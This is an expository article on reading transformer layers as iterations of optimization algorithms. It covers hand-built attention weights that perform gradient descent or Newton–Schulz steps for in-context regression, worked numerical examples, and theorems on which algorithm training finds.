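# Transformer Layers Read as Iterations of an Optimization Algorithm

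## Transformer layers, gradient descent and learning from a prompt

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns text into a list of vectors and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which adds a correction to the vectors it receives. Iterative optimization algorithms similarly start from a guess and improve it by repeated corrections. Several researchers have proposed that a transformer's layers are in some sense the steps of such an algorithm. The proposals differ in what the algorithm is supposed to optimize, and they vary widely in how much evidence supports them.

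### What a layer computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers, its embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture with a six-layer encoder and vectors of 512 numbers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Three trained matrices turn the vector x_i of token i into a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

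a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d_k) / Σ_r exp(q_i·k_r / √d_k)

Here d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. Token i then receives the weighted average of the values, after multiplication by one more trained matrix:

x_i ← x_i + W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

A real layer runs several of these operations ("heads") in parallel and adds their results. In language models, the sums include only token i and the tokens before it, so predictions can't use later text.

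The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that treats each token separately:

x_i ← x_i + W_2 σ(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2

The function σ acts on each number by itself, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero.

Both parts add their output to what was there before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. If x_l stands for all the token vectors together as they enter layer l, then one layer is

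x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

where f_l covers the attention update and the MLP update that follows it. This form leaves out normalization, a rescaling of the vectors that keeps their size under control. The 2017 design rescaled the residual stream itself after each addition. Many later models rescale only the input to each part, and for them the additive form is exact.

Theoretical work often simplifies further and drops the softmax. The result is linear attention:

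x_i ← x_i + W_O Σ_j (q_i·k_j) v_j

The weights are now plain dot products, which can be negative and need not sum to one. Much of the exact mathematics on transformers as optimizers concerns this version, but most language models keep the softmax, so it matters which version a result is about.

### The comparison with gradient descent

Gradient descent is the basic method for minimizing a loss L(w), a number that measures how badly a model with parameters w performs. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the algorithm repeatedly takes a step the other way:

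w_(k+1) = w_k − η∇L(w_k)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Comparing the two equations term by term, the token vectors x_l correspond to the parameters w_k, the layer's output f_l(x_l) corresponds to the step −η∇L(w_k), and the layer number corresponds to the iteration number. In this comparison, a twelve-layer transformer takes twelve steps.

This alone is weak evidence, because one can write any sequence of vectors as "the previous vector plus a difference". The comparison becomes informative only when someone names a loss and shows that f_l follows its gradient. Most functions from vectors to vectors are not the gradient of any loss. Transformers also appear to differ from gradient descent, which applies one rule to one loss at every step. The layers of a standard transformer have separate weights, so neighbouring layers could in principle do unrelated work.

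### Learning from examples in the prompt

The most natural candidate for a loss comes from the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, showed that a large language model can pick up a task from demonstrations in its input, typically 10 to 100 of them, with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends with *chien*, the model continues with *dog*. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and meant the term to leave open whether the model learns something new from the demonstrations or recognizes a task it met in training.

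That ambiguity is hard to resolve with French nouns, because nobody knows exactly what the training text contained. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) replaced language with a problem they controlled completely. In their main experiment, a prompt consists of pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) followed by a query input x_q. (From here on, x_i is an input of the regression problem, not a token's running vector.) The labels are y_i = w·x_i, where w is a hidden weight vector drawn afresh for every prompt, and the model has to predict w·x_q.

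Statisticians have known good answers to this problem for a long time. Least squares picks the w that minimizes

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)²

If the rows of a matrix X are the inputs and y is the list of labels, the least-squares solution is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, provided the inputs span every direction. With fewer examples than dimensions, many vectors fit perfectly, and the convention is to take the shortest. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the length of w to keep noisy labels from pulling the estimate too far, which changes the formula to w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Zhao (2026) shows in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* that if the noise and the hidden weights are both Gaussian, ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the weight variance gives the Bayesian posterior mean, the best prediction in squared error.

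Gradient descent reaches the least-squares answer without inverting a matrix. From w_0 = 0 its first step is w_1 = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, so its prediction for the query is

(η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q)

This is a sum of the labels y_i, each weighted by the dot product between the query x_q and the example x_i. Linear attention has the same form, with x_q as the query, the x_i as keys and the y_i as values, and a linear attention layer with suitable weights computes this sum exactly.

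The number of steps gradient descent needs depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX. These eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The step size η must be small enough for the most curved direction, which makes progress slow in the least curved one. With η set to the inverse of the largest curvature, each step multiplies the error in the least curved direction by 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 100, cutting that error to one percent takes about 460 steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that the number of steps grows in proportion to κ log(1/ε), where ε is the target error. A network with a dozen layers that solves badly conditioned problems well is therefore unlikely to be taking one plain gradient step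 per layer.

### How regression became the test bed

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type model with 9.5 million parameters on regression prompts in 20 dimensions. Training ran for 500,000 steps, with 64 new prompts at each step. They measured squared error, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 20 noiseless examples, enough for least squares to recover w exactly, the transformer's error was 0.02. With 40 examples it was 0.0006.

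Memorization cannot account for these numbers, so the model must compute its answer from the examples in the prompt. It met 32 million weight vectors in training, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. The best match among those would leave an error of about 0.5, but the model did about as well as the original.

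A further experiment, more directly relevant to iteration, used problems in which only 3 of the 20 hidden weights were nonzero. A transformer trained on such problems performed nearly as well as Lasso, a method that exploits sparsity. Its errors were 0.58 with 5 examples and 0.09 with 10, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso. Lasso has no closed-form solution, so it normally requires iterative minimization, yet the transformer produced its answer in a single pass through its layers. The experiments did not identify the algorithm inside the network, and Garg and colleagues left open how far these results apply to large language models.

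Other researchers quickly took up the question of which algorithm transformers implement. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites this work as the source of the hypothesis that transformer layers implement optimization algorithms. Fu and colleagues largely adopted the same set-up, and Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, called linear regression an "ideal test-bed" because it is so well understood and can be solved by several distinct methods. However, the task contains no language, and its loss is unusually simple. The loss has a single minimum value and constant curvature, which makes it easier to minimize with gradient methods than almost any other.

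### What is being optimized

The phrase "layers as optimization steps" covers three easily confused ideas, which differ in which quantity changes from step to step.

On one reading, the layers optimize a set of implicit weights, which are the parameters of a small model, such as the vector w of a linear regression, that the network fits inside its activations as the prompt passes through the layers. The objective is an in-context loss, computed from the examples in the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version, in which the forward pass performs gradient-based optimization of such a loss. The network need not store w explicitly. Changing w by Δw has the same effect on the loss as keeping w fixed and subtracting Δw·x_i from each label, so a layer can carry out the step by editing the labels stored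 in the tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues connect their finding to mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that itself runs an optimizer. They expect their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

A second group of researchers treats the token vectors as the variables. An energy function assigns a single number to the whole set of vectors, and each layer moves the vectors along the gradient of this energy. This needs no labelled examples, so it could apply to any text. Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026), in *YuriiFormer*, relate attention to the energy Σ_ij exp(x_i·x_j), where the x_i are token vectors, and the MLP to a second energy that treats each token separately. Trained matrices modify both gradients and can make tokens attract or repel one another depending on the layer, so Zimin and colleagues do not claim that a transformer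 consistently lowers, or raises, one fixed energy. This concession considerably weakens the comparison with gradient descent on a loss, because the objective may change at every layer.

The remaining idea turns the direction of time. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, start from the fact that the sum in linear attention, Σ_j v_j (k_j·q_i), equals a matrix times the query, W_i q_i, and that this matrix grows by one term per token:

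W_i = W_(i−1) + v_i k_iᵀ

The entries of W_i are fast weights, which the layer updates as it processes the text, while the slow weights are fixed by training. The optimization steps run from token to token within one layer, rather than from layer to layer. Simply adding terms is optimization only in a weak sense. Schlag and colleagues also propose a corrected rule that first looks up the value W_(i−1) k_i already stored under the new key, then writes only a fraction of the difference between v_i and that value. This rule is a gradient step on the squared error of the lookup.

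The same equation can support more than one of these readings. For example, von Oswald and colleagues built their account of depth on Schlag and colleagues' account of the sequence. But evidence for one reading is not necessarily evidence for another. If a regression model refines an implicit w through its layers, we can't infer from this whether token vectors in a language model descend an energy.

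### Four claims about an algorithm

The sentence "transformers do gradient descent" can also mean four things of different strength.

- *Expressible*: there exist weights with which the network would run the algorithm.
- *Learned*: training finds such weights.
- *Matched*: the trained network's outputs agree with those of the algorithm.
- *Implemented*: the network's internal computation causally follows the algorithm's steps.

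A proof that a transformer can implement an algorithm does not show that training will produce that algorithm. Such proofs work by construction, and Akyürek and colleagues describe theirs as bounds on what suffices to implement an algorithm "(though not necessarily learn)" it. Training can produce a different algorithm even when the target is explicit. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a single layer that receives ordinary gradient descent as its teacher but learns a related update, normalized gradient descent.

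Theorems that training finds weights that implement the optimization algorithm usually apply to small, simplified networks, where one can read the algorithm directly from the weights. They don't cover full transformers with softmax and MLPs, so researchers have to test by experiment whether those models agree with the algorithm.

Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Any two methods that reach the least-squares solution give the same predictions, even if they compute it differently. Akyürek and colleagues' main measure, the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, by design does not depend on how either set was computed. Evidence that a transformer implements a particular algorithm has to come from inside the network, for instance from interventions on its activations, and is harder to obtain. Even on a simple regression task, *In-context learning of solution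 to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) supplies explicit weights for a closed-form least-squares solution but still reports that the trained transformer "is not fully explained".

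## Hand-built weights that make attention perform optimization steps

The weakest claim about transformers and gradient descent is that some weights make attention perform gradient descent steps. It is also the easiest to prove, because one can write the weights down. For linear regression, von Oswald and colleagues do this with four simple matrices in their Proposition 1.

### A gradient step as an edit of the labels

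Let the model be y = Wx, where W is a matrix if the labels are vectors and a single row if they are numbers. One gradient step on the squared-error loss changes W by

ΔW = −(η/n) Σ_i (Wx_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

After the step, the error on example i is

(W + ΔW)x_i − y_i = Wx_i − (y_i − ΔW x_i)

The right-hand side is the old weights' error against a new label, y_i − ΔW x_i, so a layer can take the step by editing the labels in its tokens.

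To do this with attention, von Oswald and colleagues put each example into one token, e_j = (x_j, y_j). In the matrices below, the first row and column of blocks correspond to the input and the second to the label. Semicolons separate the rows, I is an identity matrix, and W_0 is the regression model's starting weight.

W_K = W_Q = [ I, 0 ; 0, 0 ]

W_V = [ 0, 0 ; W_0, −I ]

W_O = (η/n) I

The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label, so the score between tokens i and j is x_i·x_j. The value matrix turns token i into (0, W_0x_i − y_i), which is the starting model's error on that example. With the softmax removed, the head adds to token j

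(η/n) Σ_i (0, W_0x_i − y_i)(x_i·x_j) = (0, −ΔW x_j)

The input stays the same and the label becomes y_j − ΔW x_j. The same matrices apply at every position, so a single head updates all the labels at once.

The query has no label. Its label slot starts at −W_0x_q and follows the same update rule as the other label slots, so it changes by −ΔW x_q and becomes −(W_0 + ΔW)x_q. This is the negative of the updated model's prediction, so multiplying by −1 at the end gives the prediction.

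K layers take K gradient steps, and each step can have its own size. If W_0 is zero, the value matrix only negates the label, and the next layer can apply the same matrices to the updated labels. These hold the residuals, the part of each original label that the current model fails to explain. For squared error, the next gradient depends on the labels only through the residuals.

### Three layers on two data points

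Suppose the prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line y = 2x. The query is 3, so the correct answer is 6. Let the starting weight be 0 and η = 0.2, so η/n = 0.1.

In the first layer the values are −2 and −4. The label of (1, 2) changes by 0.1 × (−2·1·1 − 4·2·1) = −1, and the label of (2, 4) by 0.1 × (−2·1·2 − 4·2·2) = −2. The query's slot changes by 0.1 × (−2·1·3 − 4·2·3) = −3. Repeating the calculation gives:

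| Layers applied | Implicit weight | Label entry of (1, 2) | Label entry of (2, 4) | Query's slot | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining error. No token contains the implicit weight itself, but one can compute it, for instance by dividing the prediction by 3.

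The calculation leaves the query out of the keys and values. In the first layer this makes no difference, because the query's slot is zero. In the second layer the slot is −3, the same as the residual of an example at x = 3 with label 0. Including the query there would move the prediction from 3 down to 1.8 instead of up to 4.5. Von Oswald and colleagues say the query can be included if the starting weights are close to zero, but that argument applies only to the first layer.

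With two more nonzero blocks, the same head can also improve the conditioning of the inputs. Putting I in the top left of W_V and −γI in the top left of W_O changes each input, including the query's, from x_j to x_j − γXᵀX x_j. Von Oswald and colleagues call the combined method GD++. An eigenvalue λ of XᵀX becomes λ(1 − γλ)². With eigenvalues 10 and 1 and γ = 0.05, the new values are 2.5 and about 0.9, so the condition number falls from 10 to 2.8 and later steps make faster progress. At γ = 0.1, however, the larger eigenvalue would become zero, and the network would lose that direction of the data.

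### Curved functions and separate tokens

A linear model can't fit a curve, and examples in text don't come already paired. Two further propositions address these problems by using other parts of the transformer.

Proposition 2 uses the MLP. If an MLP changes the input part of each token from x_j to m(x_j) and leaves the label alone, the attention layer after it takes a gradient step on

(1/2n) Σ_i ‖W m(x_i) − y_i‖²

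This is linear regression on a learned representation. For example, the points (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on the curve y = x². The best straight line through the origin has slope 1.8 and predicts 5.4 for a query of 3. If the MLP supplies x² as the feature, a weight of 1 fits both points and predicts 9.

Starting from zero weights, one such step predicts (η/n) Σ_i y_i m(x_i)·m(x_q). Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, a sum of the labels weighted by how similar each example is to the query. For one layer, then, "gradient descent" and "kernel smoothing" describe the same computation. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the gradient reading is better because it extends to deeper networks, where later layers correct the labels. But Proposition 2 is least complete for deeper networks, because a standard transformer has an MLP after every attention layer, and these MLPs could alter the features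 or the labels between steps. Von Oswald and colleagues get a multi-step version by ignoring every MLP except the first, and leave the general case open.

The gradient head multiplies each label by its own input, so both have to be in the same token. In a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house*, the input and label are in separate tokens. Proposition 3 adds an earlier attention layer that copies the label into the input's token. Each token carries a position code, a vector with a single 1 in it. The key matrix picks out a token's own code and the query matrix picks out the code shifted by one place, so the score is 1 for the next token and 0 for the rest. The head then overwrites the position code with the next token's label, which leaves (x_j, y_j) in one token. The proposition also covers softmax attention, if the scores are scaled up until the matching token gets nearly all the weight.

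Copying an input and its label into the same token uses up a layer. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention model with inputs and labels in separate tokens, it matched one gradient step rather than two. They failed to train it with linear attention in both layers and had to put the softmax back in the first. Their hand-built version also copies from a later token to an earlier one, which is not possible in language models. In a language model, the input would have to be copied forward into the label's token.

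### Inverting a matrix with attention

One gradient step per layer is expensive when the condition number is large. An alternative is to compute the inverse in the least-squares formula w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Write S for XᵀX. The Newton–Schulz iteration starts from a rough estimate M_0 of the inverse and repeats

M_(k+1) = 2M_k − M_k S M_k

Each Newton–Schulz step squares the error I − SM_k. In the worked example, S is 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy is 10. From M_0 = 0.1, the iteration gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, close to the true inverse of 0.2. The corresponding regression weights are 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent takes eight steps to reach 1.992 instead of three.

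Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, give weights with which a linear attention layer performs one such step. If H is the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, a head without softmax adds to H the product

(W_V H)(W_K H)ᵀ(W_Q H)

where W_V now includes the output matrix. The rows of H contain M_k, S and an identity matrix in separate blocks. One head selects −M_k as the value, S as the key and M_k as the query, and so adds −M_k S M_k. Another head selects M_k and two copies of the identity, and so adds M_k. The residual stream already holds M_k, so the total is 2M_k − M_k S M_k. This works in one layer because S is symmetric. For a general matrix the construction takes two.

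A complete regression with T iterations takes T + 3 layers, because computing S takes one layer and turning M_T into a prediction takes two. Newton–Schulz can need far fewer layers than gradient descent, since its number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the condition number. In the earlier example with a condition number of 100, gradient descent needed about 460 steps, while Newton–Schulz needs 16 if it starts from M_0 = S/λ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S. However, it needs more memory. Gradient descent can overwrite one weight vector, but here the tokens must hold S, M_k and the identity, which takes 4d + 3 numbers per token for d-dimensional inputs.

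*An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) explains why the designer needs to put an identity matrix in the input. Linear attention always multiplies three matrices taken from the input, so it can compute a product of two only if the third is the identity. Hagiwara adds a trainable bias matrix to each of the three factors. The modified layer can output any constant matrix, the input itself, or a product of two or three parts of the input, and it can run gradient descent for ridge regression on a more natural input. However, each bias matrix has a row for every token, so the layer works for only one prompt length, and it is a different component from the attention in language models.

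Giannou and colleagues also trained linear attention models with one to six layers on problems with 10 dimensions and 50 examples. On inputs in the training range, the models' outputs lay between those of Newton–Schulz and those of a third-order variant, which cubes the error at each step. A plausible reason is that each layer multiplies three matrices, so the highest power of S that the network can form at most triples per layer, reaching 3 after one layer and 9 after two. Newton–Schulz reaches 3 after one step and 7 after two, while the third-order variant reaches 5 and 17. The layers can therefore do slightly more than Newton–Schulz requires, but not enough for the third-order variant. Outside the training range, the models' outputs stopped following the underlying linear function. The match is therefore only between outputs over a limited range, and I − SM_k need not appear anywhere inside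 the trained models.

Logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no labels, has no closed-form solution. Giannou and colleagues construct transformer weights that run Newton's method on it, multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. Attention does the multiplications, and MLPs approximate the probabilities and the step size. Each Newton step takes 11 layers, plus two for every iteration of the matrix inversion. The bound on the width grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error per step. In their experiments, trained transformers approximated Newton's method with fewer layers than the construction uses, so it probably does not describe what those models learned.

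### Other losses, and choosing between algorithms

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, take gradient descent beyond squared error. In their design every token holds an explicit copy of the weight vector w next to its own x_i and y_i. If the loss on one example is ℓ(w·x_i, y_i), the gradient over the prompt is

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ′(w·x_i, y_i) x_i

where ℓ′ is the derivative with respect to the prediction w·x_i. The query supplies w, the key supplies x_i and y_i, and the value supplies x_i. Attention then only has to compute ℓ′ from the score. For this purpose Bai and colleagues replace the softmax with the function σ(t) = max(t, 0), divided by the number of examples. With squared error, ℓ′ is w·x_i − y_i, which equals σ(w·x_i − y_i) − σ(y_i − w·x_i), so two heads compute it exactly. For the logistic loss, a sum of many such functions approximates ℓ′, and the number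 of heads grows roughly as 1/ε².

With these heads, L + 1 layers approximate L steps of gradient descent on a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped and has no separate local minima. The layers' small errors add up without compounding. On a nonconvex loss, such as a two-layer neural network's, they can grow exponentially with depth.

The size bounds that Bai and colleagues call mild are mild only for well-conditioned problems. Their ridge regression construction uses about 2κ log(B/2ε) layers, where κ is the condition number after regularization and B limits the size of the predictions. With κ = 10 and B/2ε = 100, it needs 94 layers, close to GPT-3's 96. With κ = 100 and the same B/2ε, it needs more than 900.

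The same design can run Lasso, which the transformer in Garg and colleagues' experiments nearly matched on sparse problems. After each gradient step, Lasso moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. An MLP with at most 2d hidden units can do this. With enough layers, a single forward pass can therefore run the whole minimization.

Bai and colleagues then combine several algorithms in one network, which selects among them according to the prompt. They describe two ways to do this:

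- *Validation after fitting.* The network divides the examples into a training part and a validation part. It runs several ridge regressions in parallel on the training part, each with a different penalty. Three more layers compare their errors on the validation part and output a weighted average of the best ones.
- *Testing before fitting.* One attention layer with six heads checks whether the labels are all 0 or 1. If they are, the network outputs the logistic regression prediction, and otherwise the least-squares one.

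Validation is useful when the noise level varies from prompt to prompt, because the best ridge penalty depends on the noise. For a mixture of K noise levels, Bai and colleagues prove that the constructed network's expected error exceeds the lowest possible by at most a term of order (log K/n)^(1/3). Halving this term takes eight times as many examples.

Bai and colleagues also trained transformers on regression problems with mixed noise levels in 20 dimensions. A single model came close to the best ridge regression at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, while models trained at one level did worse at the other. The result also held for a GPT-2-type model with softmax and a causal mask. Another model handled both regression and classification. This is good evidence that trained transformers adapt their predictions to the prompt, but it does not show that they hold out a validation set. The theoretically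 best predictor for mixed noise is a weighted mixture of ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the examples, and a model that had learned to compute this mixture directly would give very similar outputs. Bai and colleagues list how their trained models work internally as an open question.

### What the constructions assume

None of these networks is quite the transformer of a language model. The three main designs differ from it as follows.

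| | von Oswald and colleagues, gradient step | Giannou and colleagues, Newton–Schulz step | Bai and colleagues, convex losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Plain dot products | Plain dot products | max(t, 0), divided by n |
| Causal mask | None; the query supplies no keys or values | None | None in the main results; a flag marks the query |
| Input | x and y in one token | x and y in one token, plus identity matrices | x and y in one token, plus flags and empty space for w |
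| Number of examples | Sets the factor η/n in W_O | Affects the safe range for M_0 | Attention itself divides by n |
| Weight matrices | Almost all zeros | Almost all zeros | Selected blocks of each token |

A softmax head returns a weighted average in which the highest score dominates. In the worked example, the query's scores with the two examples are 3 and 6. Gradient descent needs weights in the ratio 1 to 2, but softmax turns the scores into 0.05 and 0.95. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest using two softmax heads to approximate the dot product. For small scores, exp(t) is close to 1 + t, so subtracting one head from the other cancels the constant and leaves roughly the dot product. A term involving the average input also remains unless the inputs are centred on zero.

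Other constructions keep the softmax and implement a different algorithm. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) gives weights with which softmax attention takes one step of kernel gradient descent for classification. The step size adapts to the prompt because the softmax divides by the sum of the similarities between the query and the examples, instead of by the fixed number n. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* stacks softmax layers, each of which updates the weights using the gradient divided by the loss. The softmax suits this update because, if the loss is a sum of terms exp(−y_i w·x_i), its gradient divided by its value is exactly a softmax-weighted average of the vectors −y_i x_i. Softmax attention is therefore better suited to normalized steps, and results about plain gradient descent do not automatically carry over to it.

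**Causal mask.** With a causal mask, an early example cannot attend to later ones, so its label receives only part of the correction. In the worked example, the first layer would reduce the label entry of (1, 2) to 1.8 instead of the 1 shown in the table. The query comes last, so its first step is still correct, but the prediction after the second layer would be 4.74 instead of 4.5. That happens to be closer to the right answer, but the computation is no longer gradient descent on the loss over all the examples. Bai and colleagues say that many of their results extend to causal models, with a different input format.

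Training fixes W_O, so the factor η/n can't adjust to the number of examples n in each prompt. A fixed construction therefore works only for prompts of roughly the length it was designed for, unless the attention itself divides by n. If the prompt in the worked example repeated each point four times, the factor of 0.1 would be four times too large, and the implicit weight would alternate between 0 and 4 without settling.

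With 10-dimensional inputs, numerical labels and a starting weight of zero, the gradient head depends on two sparse 11-by-11 matrix products. W_KᵀW_Q has ten nonzero entries out of 121, and W_O W_V has one. The individual matrices can be much denser, because the head computes the same function whenever these products are the same. Anyone looking for the construction in a trained network should therefore compare the products.

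### What an existence proof establishes

The constructions prove that attention and addition can run gradient descent and invert a matrix, at least in the simplified architectures the proofs cover. They also make the loose analogy between layers and optimization steps testable. Proposition 1 gives the matrix products expected in a one-layer network, up to a scaling factor, and the number each label slot should contain after every layer.

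An existence proof doesn't show which algorithm a particular network uses. The same least-squares problem has at least three hand-built solutions. One edits the labels, another stores w explicitly in every token, and another builds up the inverse of XᵀX. All three can give nearly the same predictions, but they leave different values in the residual stream. Finding no copy of w there is evidence against Bai and colleagues' design, but not against gradient descent, because von Oswald and colleagues' version never stores w.

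The layer counts in these constructions are upper bounds on the depth a network needs, and they depend partly on the designer's ingenuity. An earlier general-purpose construction used thirteen layers for one step of matrix inversion, and Giannou and colleagues reduced that to one or two. A trained network may use a shorter method that nobody has written down.

Existence proofs support a limited conclusion about training. Bai and colleagues show that, given enough training prompts, the network with the lowest training loss in a suitable class predicts nearly as well as their construction, though it may compute its predictions in a completely different way. The guarantee also holds only if training reaches the lowest loss, which gradient-based training of a transformer may not do. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly question whether training would ever find the weights in the more elaborate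 construction by Akyürek and colleagues, which uses several layers for a single gradient step.

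## Theorems about which algorithm training finds

Training adjusts a transformer's weights to lower its training loss, which in these theorems is the average squared error over all the prompts the task can generate. (The in-context loss concerns a single prompt.) One way to show that training finds gradient descent is to prove that gradient descent gives the lowest possible training loss. A stronger proof follows the weights through training to show where they end up.

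### One linear attention layer

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, study one head of linear attention, with each input and its label in one token and no MLP. The inputs and the hidden weights w are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and the labels w·x_i carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². They prove that all weights with the lowest possible training loss give the same prediction:

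η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q)

This is one step of gradient descent from zero, with the factor 1/n absorbed into η. Von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built weights are one way to compute it.

The proof starts from the best possible predictor, which for this data is ridge regression with λ = σ². Minimizing the training loss amounts to bringing the layer's implicit weights as close as possible, on average, to the ridge weights ŵ. The layer can't match them exactly, because ŵ contains the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I, and one linear attention layer can only multiply and add. Mahankali and colleagues then show that replacing the target ŵ with ηXᵀy changes the training loss only by a constant. This follows from two symmetries of the data:

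- *Sign.* Flipping the signs of w and of the noise flips every label, and the flipped prompt is just as likely as the original. Any term with an odd number of label factors therefore averages to zero.
- *Rotation.* Rotating all the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged. The averages of Xᵀy yᵀX and of Xᵀy ŵᵀ must therefore both be multiples of the identity matrix, so a single number η can make the second equal η times the first.

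With that η, both targets give the same gradient at every setting of the weights. The layer can match the target ηXᵀy exactly, so the loss is lowest when it does.

One step is the best this layer can do, but it is still inaccurate. Without noise, η is 1/(n + d + 1) for n examples with d-dimensional inputs, and the error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) times that of always answering zero. In 20 dimensions with 40 examples, this ratio is 0.34, whereas Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer reached 0.0006. The single layer would need about 2,080 examples to reach 0.01.

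The optimal algorithm changes with the input distribution. Suppose the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix C, and w has covariance C⁻¹. The layer's best prediction is then η Σ_i y_i (C⁻¹x_i)·x_q, which is one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioner is part of the trained weights, so it suits the average prompt. The layer can't compute a new one from the examples in each prompt, whereas Newton–Schulz would.

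Changing the labels has much less effect. Mahankali and colleagues draw the labels from a random nonlinear function whose distribution stays the same under rotations and sign flips, such as a deep neural network with random weights. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, and only η may change. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using any more complex structure in the labels. If so, the theorem reflects the limits of what one linear layer can compute more than a tendency of training to favor gradient descent.

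Training might also get stuck before it reaches the lowest loss, because the layer multiplies its trained matrices together, which makes the loss non-convex. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, study one linear attention layer trained on Gaussian regression by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They prove that from a suitable symmetric start, training converges to a global minimum, where the layer implements a gradient step.

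### Several layers and stationary points

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, obtained nearly the same result for the minimum for a one-layer model. They also prove that the global minimum for two linear attention layers implements two steps of preconditioned gradient descent, provided that the inputs are evenly spread and the product W_O W_V has only one nonzero entry in each layer. For more layers, their theorems concern stationary points.

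A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the training loss is zero. The global minimum is one, but there can be many others. For example, the function (1 − ab)² has its minimum of 0 wherever ab = 1, but its gradient is also zero at a = b = 0, where its value is 1. Similarly, a linear attention layer is at a stationary point when all its trained matrices are zero, because it always predicts zero and a small change to any one matrix doesn't change its predictions.

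Ahn and colleagues show that the loss has a stationary point at which k layers take k steps of gradient descent preconditioned by C⁻¹. With fewer restrictions on the weights, they find another stationary point, at which the layers run a generalized GD++. Mahankali and colleagues point out that the proof for preconditioned descent shows only that the gradient can be arbitrarily small, not that it is exactly zero. Training would barely change such weights, but it may never reach them, and weights that implement a different algorithm may have a lower loss.

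### One layer applied repeatedly

A looped transformer applies the same layer several times with the same weights, which leaves fewer weights to analyse. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (2024), Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues study L loops of a linear attention layer on noiseless regression, again with covariance C for the inputs and C⁻¹ for w. They restrict the layer so that it can change the labels but not the inputs. Training adjusts only a matrix A, which weights the dot products between inputs, and a vector u, which mixes the inputs into the labels.

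The global minimum provably has u = 0 and A close to C⁻¹, so the network takes L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. However, when u is zero, any choice of A gives L steps of gradient descent with A as the preconditioner. The layer's design therefore determines most of the algorithm, and training mainly has to find a good preconditioner.

The proof also requires the number of examples in the prompt, n, to satisfy √n ≥ 8Ld²4^L, which for two loops in 10 dimensions means at least about 655 million examples. This requirement probably comes from the method of proof, because in experiments with 5-dimensional inputs, A came close to the predicted matrix even with fewer than five examples.

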